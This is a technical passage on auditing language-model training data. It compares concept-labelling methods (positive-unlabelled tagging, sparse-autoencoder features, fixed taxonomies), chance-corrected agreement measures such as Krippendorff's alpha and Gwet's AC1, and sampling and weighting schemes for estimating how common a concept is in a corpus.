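Guide Labs trained the small tagger with positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for data in which some examples have a confirmed label and the rest have none. Treating every untagged chunk as a negative example would have taught the tagger to repeat Mistral's omissions. Each pair of chunk and concept gets +1 if Mistral's tags led to the concept and 0, meaning "unknown", if they did not. The earlier account also includes −1, but only for a few concepts that the system samples and assumes to be absent.

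Learning only from the +1s would not be enough, because a tagger could then do well by assigning every concept to every chunk. It needs some penalty for false alarms, and positive-unlabelled methods can estimate one without identifying a single true negative. Let π be the prevalence of crime, the share of chunks in which it is present, and let *L* be the average penalty the tagger would incur for its crime scores if crime were absent. All the chunks together are a mixture of those with crime and those without, so

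*L*(all) = π × *L*(crime present) + (1 − π) × *L*(crime absent)

and therefore

(1 − π) × *L*(crime absent) = *L*(all) − π × *L*(crime present).

The first term on the right can be estimated from all the chunks, and the second from the tagged ones. If π is 0.05, *L*(all) is 0.10 and *L*(crime present) is 1.2, the false alarms contribute 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. Atlas uses a "non-negative" version, which replaces a negative result with zero.

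The method needs a value for π, which is what an auditor would like to find out. It also works best if the tagged chunks are typical of all the chunks that contain the concept. They probably aren't here, because Mistral is more likely to tag crime in a trial report than in a recipe that mentions a stolen pie.

The missing labels also limit how well Guide Labs can check the tagger. An ordinary precision score would count a correct tag as an error whenever Mistral had left it out, so Madsen and colleagues rely mainly on ratings of the tags that the tagger assigns. Those ratings can reveal wrong tags but not missing ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chunks concern crime and the tagger finds 30 of them. All 30 tags could get perfect ratings, but an auditor who assumed the other 970 chunks didn't concern crime would estimate that 3% of chunks do, instead of 5%.

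The FineWeb Concept Atlas, which Guide Labs made with a later version of the system, has an average of 14.73 labels per chunk. According to Monson, only 0.63 of these are for named entities, so at least 37% of chunks have no entity label. Many of those chunks may well name people or places anyway. The tone label "matter-of-fact" is on 83.58% of chunks, which makes it nearly useless for telling texts apart.

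### Features from inside a language model

The second design takes labels from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, instead of using a tagging prompt. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each text through a "reader" model to get these activations. The reader can be a different model from the one developers plan to train, because its purpose is to describe the text.

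Individual activations are hard to interpret, so Jiang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that converts the activations on a token into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

**a** = σ(**W**<sub>enc</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

**x̂** = **W**<sub>dec</sub>**a** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

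Here **x** is the activations on one token, **a** the feature values, **x̂** the reconstruction, and σ a simple function such as one that changes negative values to zero. Training sets the weights **W** and offsets **b**. It rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises non-zero feature values, so each feature tends to become active on one recognisable kind of text.

Turning the features into labels takes four steps:

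1. The reader processes the text. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on a million chatbot conversations. It has 65,536 features.
2. For each feature, the system takes the highest value on any token in the text. If a feature for dogs has values of 0, 0, 0 and 3.1 on the words "I saw a dog", the text gets 3.1.
3. It converts that number into a yes or no, so every text has a yes or no for every feature.
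4. A language model names each feature once, from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not. The names then serve for any corpus.

An SAE can detect how a text is written as well as what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating the French phrase for "of the fear and". This makes SAEs useful for finding verbal habits in training data.

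The names are less dependable than the features because they come from so few examples. If one in ten of the phrases that activate a feature differs in meaning from the rest, ten random examples will miss that meaning about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead has a language model write a description from the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. This gives the model more detail, but the strongest examples may not resemble the weaker ones that also count as a "yes" in step 3.

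A feature's name can also be hard to connect with the concept an auditor is looking for. In a dataset of responses written in different tones, one of the features that best distinguished the "organized" tone was named for question-and-answer transitions in educational content. Jiang and colleagues renamed the 200 most relevant features before interpreting differences between models, because some existing names were poor.

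Another problem is *feature splitting*, in which a single concept is spread over several narrower features. An SAE might have features for burglary, fraud, arrests and prison but none for crime in general. An auditor who uses only one of them will underestimate how common crime is in the corpus. Bhalla and colleagues deal with this by grouping features that tend to be active together and using the groups to look for broader behaviours.

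*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The SAE has a general feature that doesn't activate in some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature activates instead. This happens because training penalizes active features. If every text about smuggling is also about crime, the SAE can build "crime" into its smuggling feature and leave the crime feature at zero, which reduces the number of active features by one. The crime feature would still look convincing, since its examples would be about crime.

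Absorption could hide the association an audit is meant to find. If the SAE had a specific feature for Norwegian smugglers, the crime feature might be inactive mainly where the criminals were Norwegian. Taking each feature's highest value over a whole document makes this less likely, because the crime feature has to be active on only one token. But longer documents then have more chances to activate every feature.

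Some concepts have no usable feature. An SAE learns features from its training data, so one trained on chatbot conversations may have none for a subject people rarely raise with chatbots. Developers can also remove features. Jiang and colleagues found names for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE, and they suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, the missing 6% could include some of the features a safety audit needs most.

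A zero from an SAE therefore differs from a missing tag in Atlas, because the SAE computes a value for every named feature and the zero is a measurement. But the zero only means that the feature was inactive, and absorption, splitting or a bad name can all make a feature inactive when the concept is present.

### Fixed taxonomies applied by small classifiers

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories into which the classifier must place every document. WebOrganizer, introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), is the closest of these systems to traditional content analysis. It gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, so a physics tutorial and a physics paper share a topic but not a format.

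Wettig and colleagues drafted the categories after studying existing web directories. After Llama-3.1-405B classified sample pages, they read the results and revised the categories. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model had trouble separating them, and they wrote guidance for other unclear cases. This resembles piloting a codebook, except that the categories partly depend on what the model can distinguish. An auditor who wants to separate comment sections from forums would have to write a new category.

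Once the categories were final, Wettig and colleagues trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. They trained the classifiers first on a million pages labelled by the 8-billion-parameter Llama, then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter version.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, labels 23.6 billion web documents in twelve categories, including subject, page type, depth of reasoning and text extraction errors. Each document gets one label per category and may get a second. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters labelled a sample, and a version with half a billion parameters was trained to reproduce its labels.

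Essential AI also reports agreement, in the form of a variant of Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. The comparison is with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from people, and two sets of labels count as agreeing if they have any label in common. On randomly chosen web pages, the large Qwen model scored 0.74 and the small one 0.71. That small drop conceals much larger changes in individual categories:

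| Category | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, broadest level | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Subject, middle level | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Subject, finest level | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction errors | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The average would badly mislead anyone using the labels for extraction errors. Agreement also falls as subjects become more specific, which is a concern for a library of 33,000 concepts, although Atlas, unlike a taxonomy, does not force a choice between neighbouring concepts.

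Essential AI tested directly for missing labels, which Atlas's ratings cannot do. It listed 42 web addresses that people had judged to be at least 90% mathematics and measured how many of their pages the classifier labelled as mathematics. The small model labelled 97.6% of those pages as mathematics, but only 0.52% of all documents. However, sites devoted to mathematics are probably easier to recognise than a few equations on a page about something else.

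Some systems look like taxonomies but group documents by similarity instead of by definition. Marin, an open project to train language models, sorts its corpus into 40 topics and five quality bands, making 200 buckets. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that the topics come from an unsupervised embedding model. Files released by Marin (2026) contain the centres of 5,000 clusters and a table that assigns each cluster to one of the 40 topics. Documents therefore belong to a topic because their embeddings are close together. Only the quality bands come from a supervised classifier, with cut-offs that differ between prose, code and mathematics.

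Wettig and colleagues clustered web pages by their embeddings and compared the clusters with WebOrganizer's labels, using a measure that is 0 for unrelated sets of labels and 1 for identical ones. The clusters scored about 0.46 against the topic labels but only 0.13 against the format labels. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 made almost no difference. Clustering whole documents is therefore a poor way to find correlations that involve how a text is written.

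### How the designs compare with a codebook

| | Free tags (Atlas) | SAE features | Taxonomy (WebOrganizer, Essential-Web) | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the concept? | A language model names a cluster of tags | A language model names a feature that training produced | People, sometimes with a model's labels as a guide | People |
| What is the definition? | A name and one sentence | A short name | A category, sometimes with guidance for unclear cases | A full entry with examples |
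| Are there exclusion rules? | No | No | Some, mainly to separate neighbouring categories | Yes |
| What does a missing label mean? | Unknown | The feature was inactive, or does not exist | Another category fitted better | A coder judged the concept absent |
| What is the unit? | A chunk of about 150 or 256 tokens | Any text the reader can process | A whole document | Whatever the researcher chooses |

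A taxonomy comes closest to a codebook in how people define its categories, but the absence of a label is weaker evidence that a topic is absent than it seems. A crime novel could be labelled only as literature, because the classifier chooses the best category and doesn't test each one separately. Taxonomies are also too coarse for many audits. WebOrganizer includes mathematics in "Science & Technology", and none of Essential-Web's twelve categories records who a page is about.

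All of these designs have trouble with relations between concepts. For example, the codebook entry for crime attributed to a nationality gives "Thieves robbed a Norwegian tourist outside the station" as a negative example. Atlas would probably tag this sentence for theft and tourism and perhaps for Norway, and an SAE would probably have active features for the same things. Unless a concept or feature happens to capture who did what to whom, the labels would be much the same if the thieves were Norwegian and the tourist was not.

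### What tagging costs

The designs also differ in how much text they can tag with a given amount of compute. Essential AI used the small model to tag its 23.6 billion documents, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 AMD processors. The small model tagged 70 documents per second on each processor, compared with 1.4 for the large one. At the large model's speed, the job would have taken roughly 4.7 million GPU-hours.

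Shortening the output contributed more to this gain than using a smaller model. The smaller model made tagging 3.6 times as fast, cutting the average output from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times as fast, and removing the instructions from the prompt made it another 1.4 times as fast.

Atlas divides the work similarly. The 24-billion-parameter model tagged 44 million chunks, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model tagged 250 times as many. SAE labels are harder to produce at that scale if every text has to pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues searched for correlations in samples of at most about 10,000 texts. They found that comparing datasets by prompting a language model cost two to eight times as much as using an SAE, partly because SAE labels can be reused for new comparisons. Ordinary embeddings are cheaper than either, but they don't come with named concepts.

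Distillation makes category definitions harder to change. Essential AI's small model never receives the definitions, because training built them into its weights. To move the boundary of a single category, the company would have to relabel a sample with the large model, retrain the small one and run it on the whole corpus again. An auditor who needs a slightly different concept will usually find it easier to write a codebook entry and recode a sample of documents.

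## Measuring whether coders and machines agree

Suppose two people code 1,000 chunks for a rare concept, such as crime attributed to a nationality. Both say yes to 5 chunks, each says yes to 5 more that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 985. They agree on 99% of all the chunks, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them marked. An auditor could report their agreement as 0.99 or about 0.5, depending on the measure.

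### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of units to which coders give the same label. Its weakness is that coders can agree by luck, and they often will if one label is much more common than the other. The other four measures allow for this with the same formula:

(*A*<sub>o</sub> − *A*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *A*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ in how they define chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that chance agreement depends on a model of how coders would have labelled the texts without the agreement of interest, and that researchers have to choose that model.

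In the table, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of units that each coder labels yes, *p* is their average, and *n* is the total number of labels (2,000 in the example).

| Measure | What coders would do by chance | Expected agreement for a yes/no code | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Not considered | None | 0.990 |
| Scott's pi | Both draw labels at random from one shared pool | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.495 |
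| Cohen's kappa | Each draws labels at random from a separate pool | *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) | 0.495 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, but a label does not go back into the pool after a draw | 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* − 1) | 0.495 |
| Gwet's AC1 | They guess on some units only | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.990 |

Pi and kappa are equal only when both coders say yes equally often. Suppose two coders label 100 texts, both say yes to 20, both say no to 60, and they disagree on the other 20. If each says yes to 10 of those 20, both measures are 0.52. If one coder says yes to all 20, pi is still 0.52 but kappa rises to 0.55. Kappa is therefore slightly higher when coders apply different standards, which is a drawback when one of them is a machine that assigns a tag too freely.

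*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. For large samples of yes/no codes, alpha is almost identical to pi. Its advantage is that it works for any number of coders, even if each has coded only some of the units, and on a rating scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard for content analysis.

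### Why the measures diverge on rare concepts

Each coder in the example says yes to 1% of chunks. If they picked those chunks at random, both would say yes to 0.01% of chunks and no to 98.01%, so they would agree on 98.02%. They actually agreed on 99%, which is 0.98 percentage points above chance out of a possible 1.98. Kappa is therefore 0.98/1.98, or 0.495.

Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, assumed that coders guess only on units they find hard. He estimated the share of such units as at most 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 4% here, and assumed that guesses agree half the time. Expected agreement is then about 2%, so nearly all the observed agreement counts as real. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, expected agreement under AC1 cannot exceed 50% for a yes/no code, even if some coders label entirely at random.

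The same divergence occurs in published work. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people coded 90 user turns from conversations about writing. For "passive" turns, such as a simple thank-you, AC1 was 0.99 but F1 was 0.80. Those scores fit a sample in which the coders agreed on two passive turns and disagreed about one other. The 0.99 mostly reflects the 87 turns that neither coder marked as passive.

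### Which measure to trust

Supporters of AC1 regard it as a paradox that kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses AC1 to check a model's labels for rare tactics such as apologies, because annotators largely agree even when positive cases are rare. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 for some tasks in which one of two annotators gave every instance the same label, although the annotators usually agreed. If one coder says yes to everything, observed and expected agreement both equal the other coder's share of yeses, so kappa has to be 0. A coder who always gives the same answer hasn't shown any ability to tell cases apart, so this score is reasonable even if it seems harsh.

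The main objection to AC1 is that coders can score well without that ability. If the two coders had each picked 10 of the 1,000 chunks at random, AC1 would be about 0.98, even if they had never picked the same chunk. Menzner and Leidner simulated coders who ignored the texts and said yes 20% of the time. Their AC1 averaged about 0.53, while a measure like Scott's pi averaged about 0.

A fair criticism of kappa and alpha is that equally accurate coding scores lower when a concept is rare. If two coders each mislabel 10% of texts, independently of each other, alpha would be about 0.64 for a concept present in half the texts, 0.53 for one present in 20%, and only 0.07 for one present in 1%.

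For an audit, though, that fall is justified. At 1% prevalence, 10 of 1,000 chunks contain the concept. A coder with a 10% error rate finds 9 of them and wrongly marks 99 others, so 11 out of 12 yeses are wrong. Any association the auditor found with this concept would mostly describe chunks that don't contain it, yet AC1 would be 0.78.

Alpha is therefore the better main measure for an audit. AC1 makes more sense when confirming that something is absent matters as much as finding it. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers ticking defects on an aircraft inspection checklist. They also warn against choosing a measure after seeing which gives the best result.

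Whichever measure an auditor chooses, the report should also give agreement on positive cases. If both coders say yes to *a* units and only one of them says yes to *b* units, positive agreement is

2*a* / (2*a* + *b*)

In the example, positive agreement is 10/20, or 0.50, while negative agreement is 0.995. Positive agreement equals the F1 score of one coder against the other. It shows directly how far to trust the yes codes, which a search for correlations depends on. An audit that finds nothing also depends on them, because coders who miss most cases of a concept could miss the association too. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using AC1 for agreement between models but separately counting the relevant studies that each model wrongly excluded.

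Combining many concepts into one score makes the problem worse. Two coders who each gave a chunk 15 of Atlas's 33,000 concepts, with none in common, would still agree on 99.9% of the concepts. In a small real example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators coded four sentences for 31 types of bias. AC1 was 0.90 over all 31 types but 0.65 over the 11 that anyone used. The measure similar to Scott's pi was 0.23 in both cases. They add that shared absences are informative only if every coder considered every label. Atlas's tagging model did not consider every label.

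A combined pi or alpha has a different fault, which is that rare concepts hardly affect it. It is an average of the scores for each concept, weighted by 2*p*(1 − *p*). The tone label "matter-of-fact", which is on about 84% of chunks in the FineWeb Concept Atlas, would get about 137 times the weight of a concept found in one chunk per thousand. An auditor therefore needs a separate reliability figure for every concept in a reported finding.

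### Thresholds and their critics

Content analysts commonly follow thresholds associated with Krippendorff. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data that score lower. The minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. On another popular scale, by Landis and Koch, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary.

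Critics object that one cut-off can't suit every task. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews these criticisms, including a proposal to compare agreement with what other researchers achieve when they repeat the coding, and notes that low agreement can reflect texts that support more than one reading. Coders can also pass a threshold by developing unwritten conventions, as the fall in alpha for the credit-claiming codebook suggests.

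Thresholds for one agreement measure don't apply to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. In the example with 1,000 chunks, AC1 would exceed 0.800 even if the coders never agreed on a positive case.

For rare concepts, chance can also decide whether a code passes. If one coder changed one of 2,000 labels from no to yes, so that the two coders agreed on 6 positive chunks instead of 5, kappa would rise from 0.495 to 0.57 and the code would pass. A confidence interval would show this uncertainty.

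The thresholds are still useful as a warning. An auditor who reports a correlation based on a code with an alpha of 0.4 should at least explain why the result is credible. But a high alpha isn't enough to make a correlation credible, because the remaining errors may cluster where a second concept is present, and clustered errors can create a correlation by themselves.

### Four comparisons

"Agreement" in a report on automated tagging can refer to four different comparisons, and only two of them involve people.

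**Agreement between human coders** tests whether the codebook and the texts allow consistent coding. If people can't agree on a concept, their labels are a poor standard for judging a model. People can also agree and be wrong. James notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share the same biases.

Measuring agreement between a **human and a model** tests whether the model could replace one of the coders, so the natural benchmark is how well two people agree. An alpha of 0.6 between a model and a person is disappointing if two people reach 0.9, but about as good as one could expect if they also reach 0.6.

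High agreement between two models shows that the labels don't depend much on the choice of model, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are right. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of texts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of texts and are both wrong on 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, their agreement rises to 100%, but they are both wrong on 10%.

Models could easily share errors. Many learn from overlapping web text, and some learn from other models' output. They may also share habits, such as labelling by the everyday meaning of a class name instead of its definition. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B both often did this when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions. Distillation is the extreme case, because training rewards the small tagger for copying the large model's mistakes. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026)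 reports that three models agreed closely when rating qualities such as clarity and relevance, and interprets this as a sign that different raters can apply the instructions consistently. Shared habits could also explain some of the agreement, so it helps that the paper separately reports agreement between people, between models, and between people and models.

Running a model repeatedly on the same text measures its stability. Stability is not evidence of validity, because a rule that labels every text containing the word "police" as crime would agree with itself perfectly. It also doesn't reliably show which texts are easy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* ran seven open models ten times on each text, with settings that allowed the answers to vary. Qwen2.5-7B changed its label at least once on about 2% of texts, whether or not people disagreed about them. GPT-OSS-20B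 was less stable on texts where people disagreed, changing its label at least once on 41% of them, compared with 11% of texts where people agreed.

### What Atlas's 97% measures

Atlas's published validation doesn't fit any of these comparisons. Monson and colleagues had people and language models rate concepts that Atlas had already assigned. About 97% passed by scoring at least 2 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is minimally present.

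This measure of precision is permissive. Guide Labs deliberately set a low threshold because it wanted tags for minor details as well as main subjects. That may be reasonable for training an interpretable model, but in an audit, a local history that mentions the town's police station once could score a 2 for crime and then count the same as a murder report.

Ratings of assigned tags can't reveal missing ones, so the 97% success rate can't support a finding that two concepts rarely occur together. The figure also isn't corrected for chance. Some concepts would fit almost any chunk, and "matter-of-fact" would probably pass most of the time on a random one. If half of all tags would still score at least 2 after being shuffled among similar chunks, a 97% success rate would be 0.94 on the chance-corrected scale, since (0.97 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.94. If 90% of shuffled tags would pass, it would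 be only 0.70. Guide Labs could measure the baseline by mixing shuffled tags into the rating task without telling the raters.

Monson and colleagues also don't report how many assignments people rated or how well the raters agreed. A 2 from one rater and a 5 from another would both count as successes, even though the raters clearly disagreed about the chunk. The 97% covers all concepts together, so a rare concept could be assigned wrongly every time without noticeably changing the figure.

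A more useful test for an auditor would examine one concept at a time. Two people would code the same chunks without seeing Atlas's tags, marking the concept as present or absent in each. Their positive agreement would show whether the concept is clear enough to code, and the auditor could use their labels to calculate the tagger's precision and recall.

### Using disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts

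A test like this treats human labels as the standard, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disputes. The researchers took one yes/no concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, coded the texts. The three researchers, all PhD students, also coded them, using the same codebooks as the models and without discussing difficult cases.

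The human coders' agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Only three of the 14 concepts reached 0.667, and only negative campaigning reached 0.800. Some scores were low because the concept rarely appeared in the texts. When coding for commercial issues, for instance, the coders agreed on 90% of texts, but alpha was 0.37.

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other:

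| Average alpha | Seven more reliable concepts | Seven less reliable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Human with model (every model except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who coded 20 texts from each study and agreed with the three human coders less than the models did.

Texts that were hard for people to code tended to be hard for models too. The researchers set aside one human coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. For the more reliable concepts, models matched the set-aside coder on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they did not. Models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the human coders. The researchers measured this disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of models whose answer was yes. It is 0 if the models are unanimous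 and 0.5 if they split evenly. For the more reliable concepts, it averaged 0.075 when the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they weren't.

They conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and codebooks, so a model that differs from a person isn't necessarily wrong. In one experiment that supports this, they clarified the codebook for a study of advice given to US leaders during Cold War crises, and agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between the human coders and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, although Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

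This is good evidence that recent models can stand in for careful but untrained coders, but weaker evidence that either group's labels are fit for use. For half of the concepts, a model that matches human performance has an alpha of 0.28, which a content analyst would reject. Trained coders would probably have done better, as the researchers acknowledge.

They propose using disagreement among models to decide which texts people should read. An auditor would code a small random sample by hand, run several models on more texts, review the texts on which the models disagree, and revise the codebook until clearer rules no longer help. This would suit a large audit, where people can read only a tiny fraction of the corpus.

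For texts that remain ambiguous, the researchers suggest reporting a range. The lower bound counts all ambiguous texts as no, and the upper bound counts them all as yes. If 30 of 1,000 chunks clearly concern crime and 40 are ambiguous, the prevalence of crime is between 3% and 7%. These ranges can be too wide to be useful for rare concepts, but they show how much a result depends on judgement calls.

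Disagreement among models won't reveal the errors they share. The researchers asked specialists to code texts from two of the studies, including the ten from each on which the models had agreed most. On those texts, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the models about 90% of the time. On the ten from each study on which the models had disagreed most, the specialists agreed with each other 60% of the time. So the models' disagreement helped identify texts that specialists found hard, but specialists sometimes disagreed with labels that nearly all the models had chosen. An auditor should therefore also have people check some texts on which all the models agree.

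## Choosing which texts to code

An agreement score describes only the texts that people coded, which in an audit might be a few thousand out of billions. Whether it applies to the rest of the corpus depends on how the auditor chose those texts. The same goes for any estimate of how common a concept is or how much a tagger misses.

### What counts as the corpus

A sampling frame is the list of units from which the auditor draws a sample. A training corpus has several reasonable frames, and they can give very different results.

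The auditor can sample documents, chunks or tokens. In the pool of text that Ettinger and colleagues collected for Olmo 3, academic PDFs were 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens, because they are much longer than web pages. A random sample of 3,000 documents would include about 30 of these PDFs, while a random sample of 3,000 equal-length chunks would include more than 300 from them.

Prevalence also depends on the unit. Suppose 1% of chunks mention crime. If those chunks were scattered at random, 9.6% of ten-chunk documents would mention crime (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). Mentions usually cluster in the same documents, so the true figure would be between 1% and 9.6%.

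Auditors also have to choose whether to sample before or after deduplication, the removal of repeated copies. Before deduplication, a news agency story that 200 newspapers reprinted counts 200 times. Ettinger and colleagues had 38.7 billion web documents after basic filtering. They found that 67% were exact copies of others, and removing near-copies too left 9.8 billion.

The deduplicated text isn't quite what the model trains on either, because developers deliberately repeat some documents and drop others. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, training omits the lowest-quality 40% of documents on a topic and uses the best 5% seven times. Mathematical web pages rose from 0.4% of the tokens in the pool to 2.6% of those in the training mix. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another openly documented model, whose developers restored some of the duplication they had removed by basing repetition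 on the number of copies in the original crawl. They used a web document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, and ten times if it had more than 1,000.

A small invented corpus shows how much the frame can matter. After deduplication, it has 1,000 documents, 20 of them about crime. The crime documents average 500 tokens and had 10 copies each in the raw crawl, while the others average 1,000 tokens and had 2 copies each. A quality filter drops half of the crime documents. Training uses the remaining crime documents once and the other documents 1.5 times on average.

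| Frame | About crime | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 200 | 2,160 | 9.3% |
| Deduplicated documents | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Deduplicated tokens | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.0% |
| Tokens, counting repeats in training | 5,000 | 1,475,000 | 0.3% |

All four figures are correct. The last is usually the most relevant to what a model might learn, because it measures how much of the training consists of text about crime. The second is more useful for deciding how many documents to remove. If an audit reports "prevalence" without naming the frame, readers can't tell which of the four figures it is.

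### Ways of drawing the sample

In a **simple random sample**, every unit has the same chance of selection. Developers often store a corpus in files sorted by source, so the first thousand documents in a file are not a random sample. To get one, the auditor can number all the documents and draw numbers at random.

**Stratified sampling** divides the frame into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. For example, Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion meant to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. If an auditor sampled 3,000 chunks at random from both stages together, only about 50 would come from the later stage. Treating the later stage as its own stratum guarantees enough chunks to examine. Stratifying also makes the overall estimate more precise if prevalence differs between strata, as Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate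 Recall Confidence Intervals*.

**Cluster sampling** draws whole groups, such as websites or long documents, and codes several units from each. It saves time when coders have to read the surrounding text anyway. The drawback is that chunks from one document tend to be alike, so each adds less information. If the auditor codes *m* units per cluster and the correlation between units in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of roughly

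1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 10 chunks from each of 300 documents and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 3,000 chunks then provide only about as much information as 810 chunks drawn independently.

**Two-phase sampling** takes a cheap measurement of a large sample and uses the results to choose a smaller sample for a more expensive measurement. Suppose a tagger labels a million randomly chosen documents and flags 10,000 as containing crime. People then code 500 of the flagged documents and 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. They find crime in 400 of the first group and 6 of the second.

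Simply adding these up would suggest a prevalence of 406/3,500, or 11.6%. That is far too high, because a flagged document had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and an unflagged one only a 1 in 330 chance. Inverse-probability weights correct for this by counting each flagged document 20 times and each unflagged one 330 times:

(400 × 20 + 6 × 330) / 1,000,000 = 9,980 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.0%

A document *i* selected with probability π<sub>*i*</sub> has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1/π<sub>*i*</sub>. A concept's estimated prevalence is the total weight of the coded documents that contain it, divided by the total weight of all coded documents. An auditor who uses a human-coded sample to correct a measured correlation needs the same weights.

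These weights correct for how the auditor sampled documents, but not for repetition in training. To estimate a concept's share of the training tokens, the auditor would also multiply each document's weight by its length and by the number of times training uses it. In the corpus that Held describes, the number of uses depends on which of 200 buckets the document belongs to. A simpler option is to draw random token positions from the final training mix and code the text around each one. Long and repeated documents then turn up more often in the sample, as they do in training.

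### Keyword samples and tagged texts

Reading only texts that contain a keyword or carry a tag is a quick way to find examples of a rare concept but a poor way to measure it. Keywords and taggers tend to find the most obvious cases. A search for "arrested", for example, will find police reports but probably not a memoir whose narrator steals a bicycle. Counting concepts in the chunks that Guide Labs used to train its small tagger would also be misleading, because the company chose those chunks to cover rare concepts.

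Selecting documents by tag can distort associations even more than prevalence. Suppose 1% of a million documents mention Norwegians, 1% mention crime, and the two are independent, so about 100 documents mention both. An auditor who keeps only documents with at least one of the two tags is left with 19,900, about half of which mention Norwegians and half crime. If the concepts were independent within this sample, about 25% of its documents would mention both. Only 0.5% do, so the lift seems to be 0.02 instead of 1. Leaving out the documents that mention neither has made two independent concepts look strongly negatively associated.

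Weights can't correct this sample, because the omitted documents had no chance of selection. The auditor needs to add a random sample of them and weight it accordingly. Sampling only crime documents has a similar problem. If 3% of them mention Norwegians, the auditor can't tell whether that is high without knowing what share of other documents mention Norwegians.

### What a sample can show about rare concepts

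If a concept has prevalence *p*, a random sample of *n* documents will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an auditor finds no cases in 3,000 documents, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is therefore about 0.1%. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to a million cases. Lowering the limit to 1,000 cases would require a sample of three million documents with no cases.

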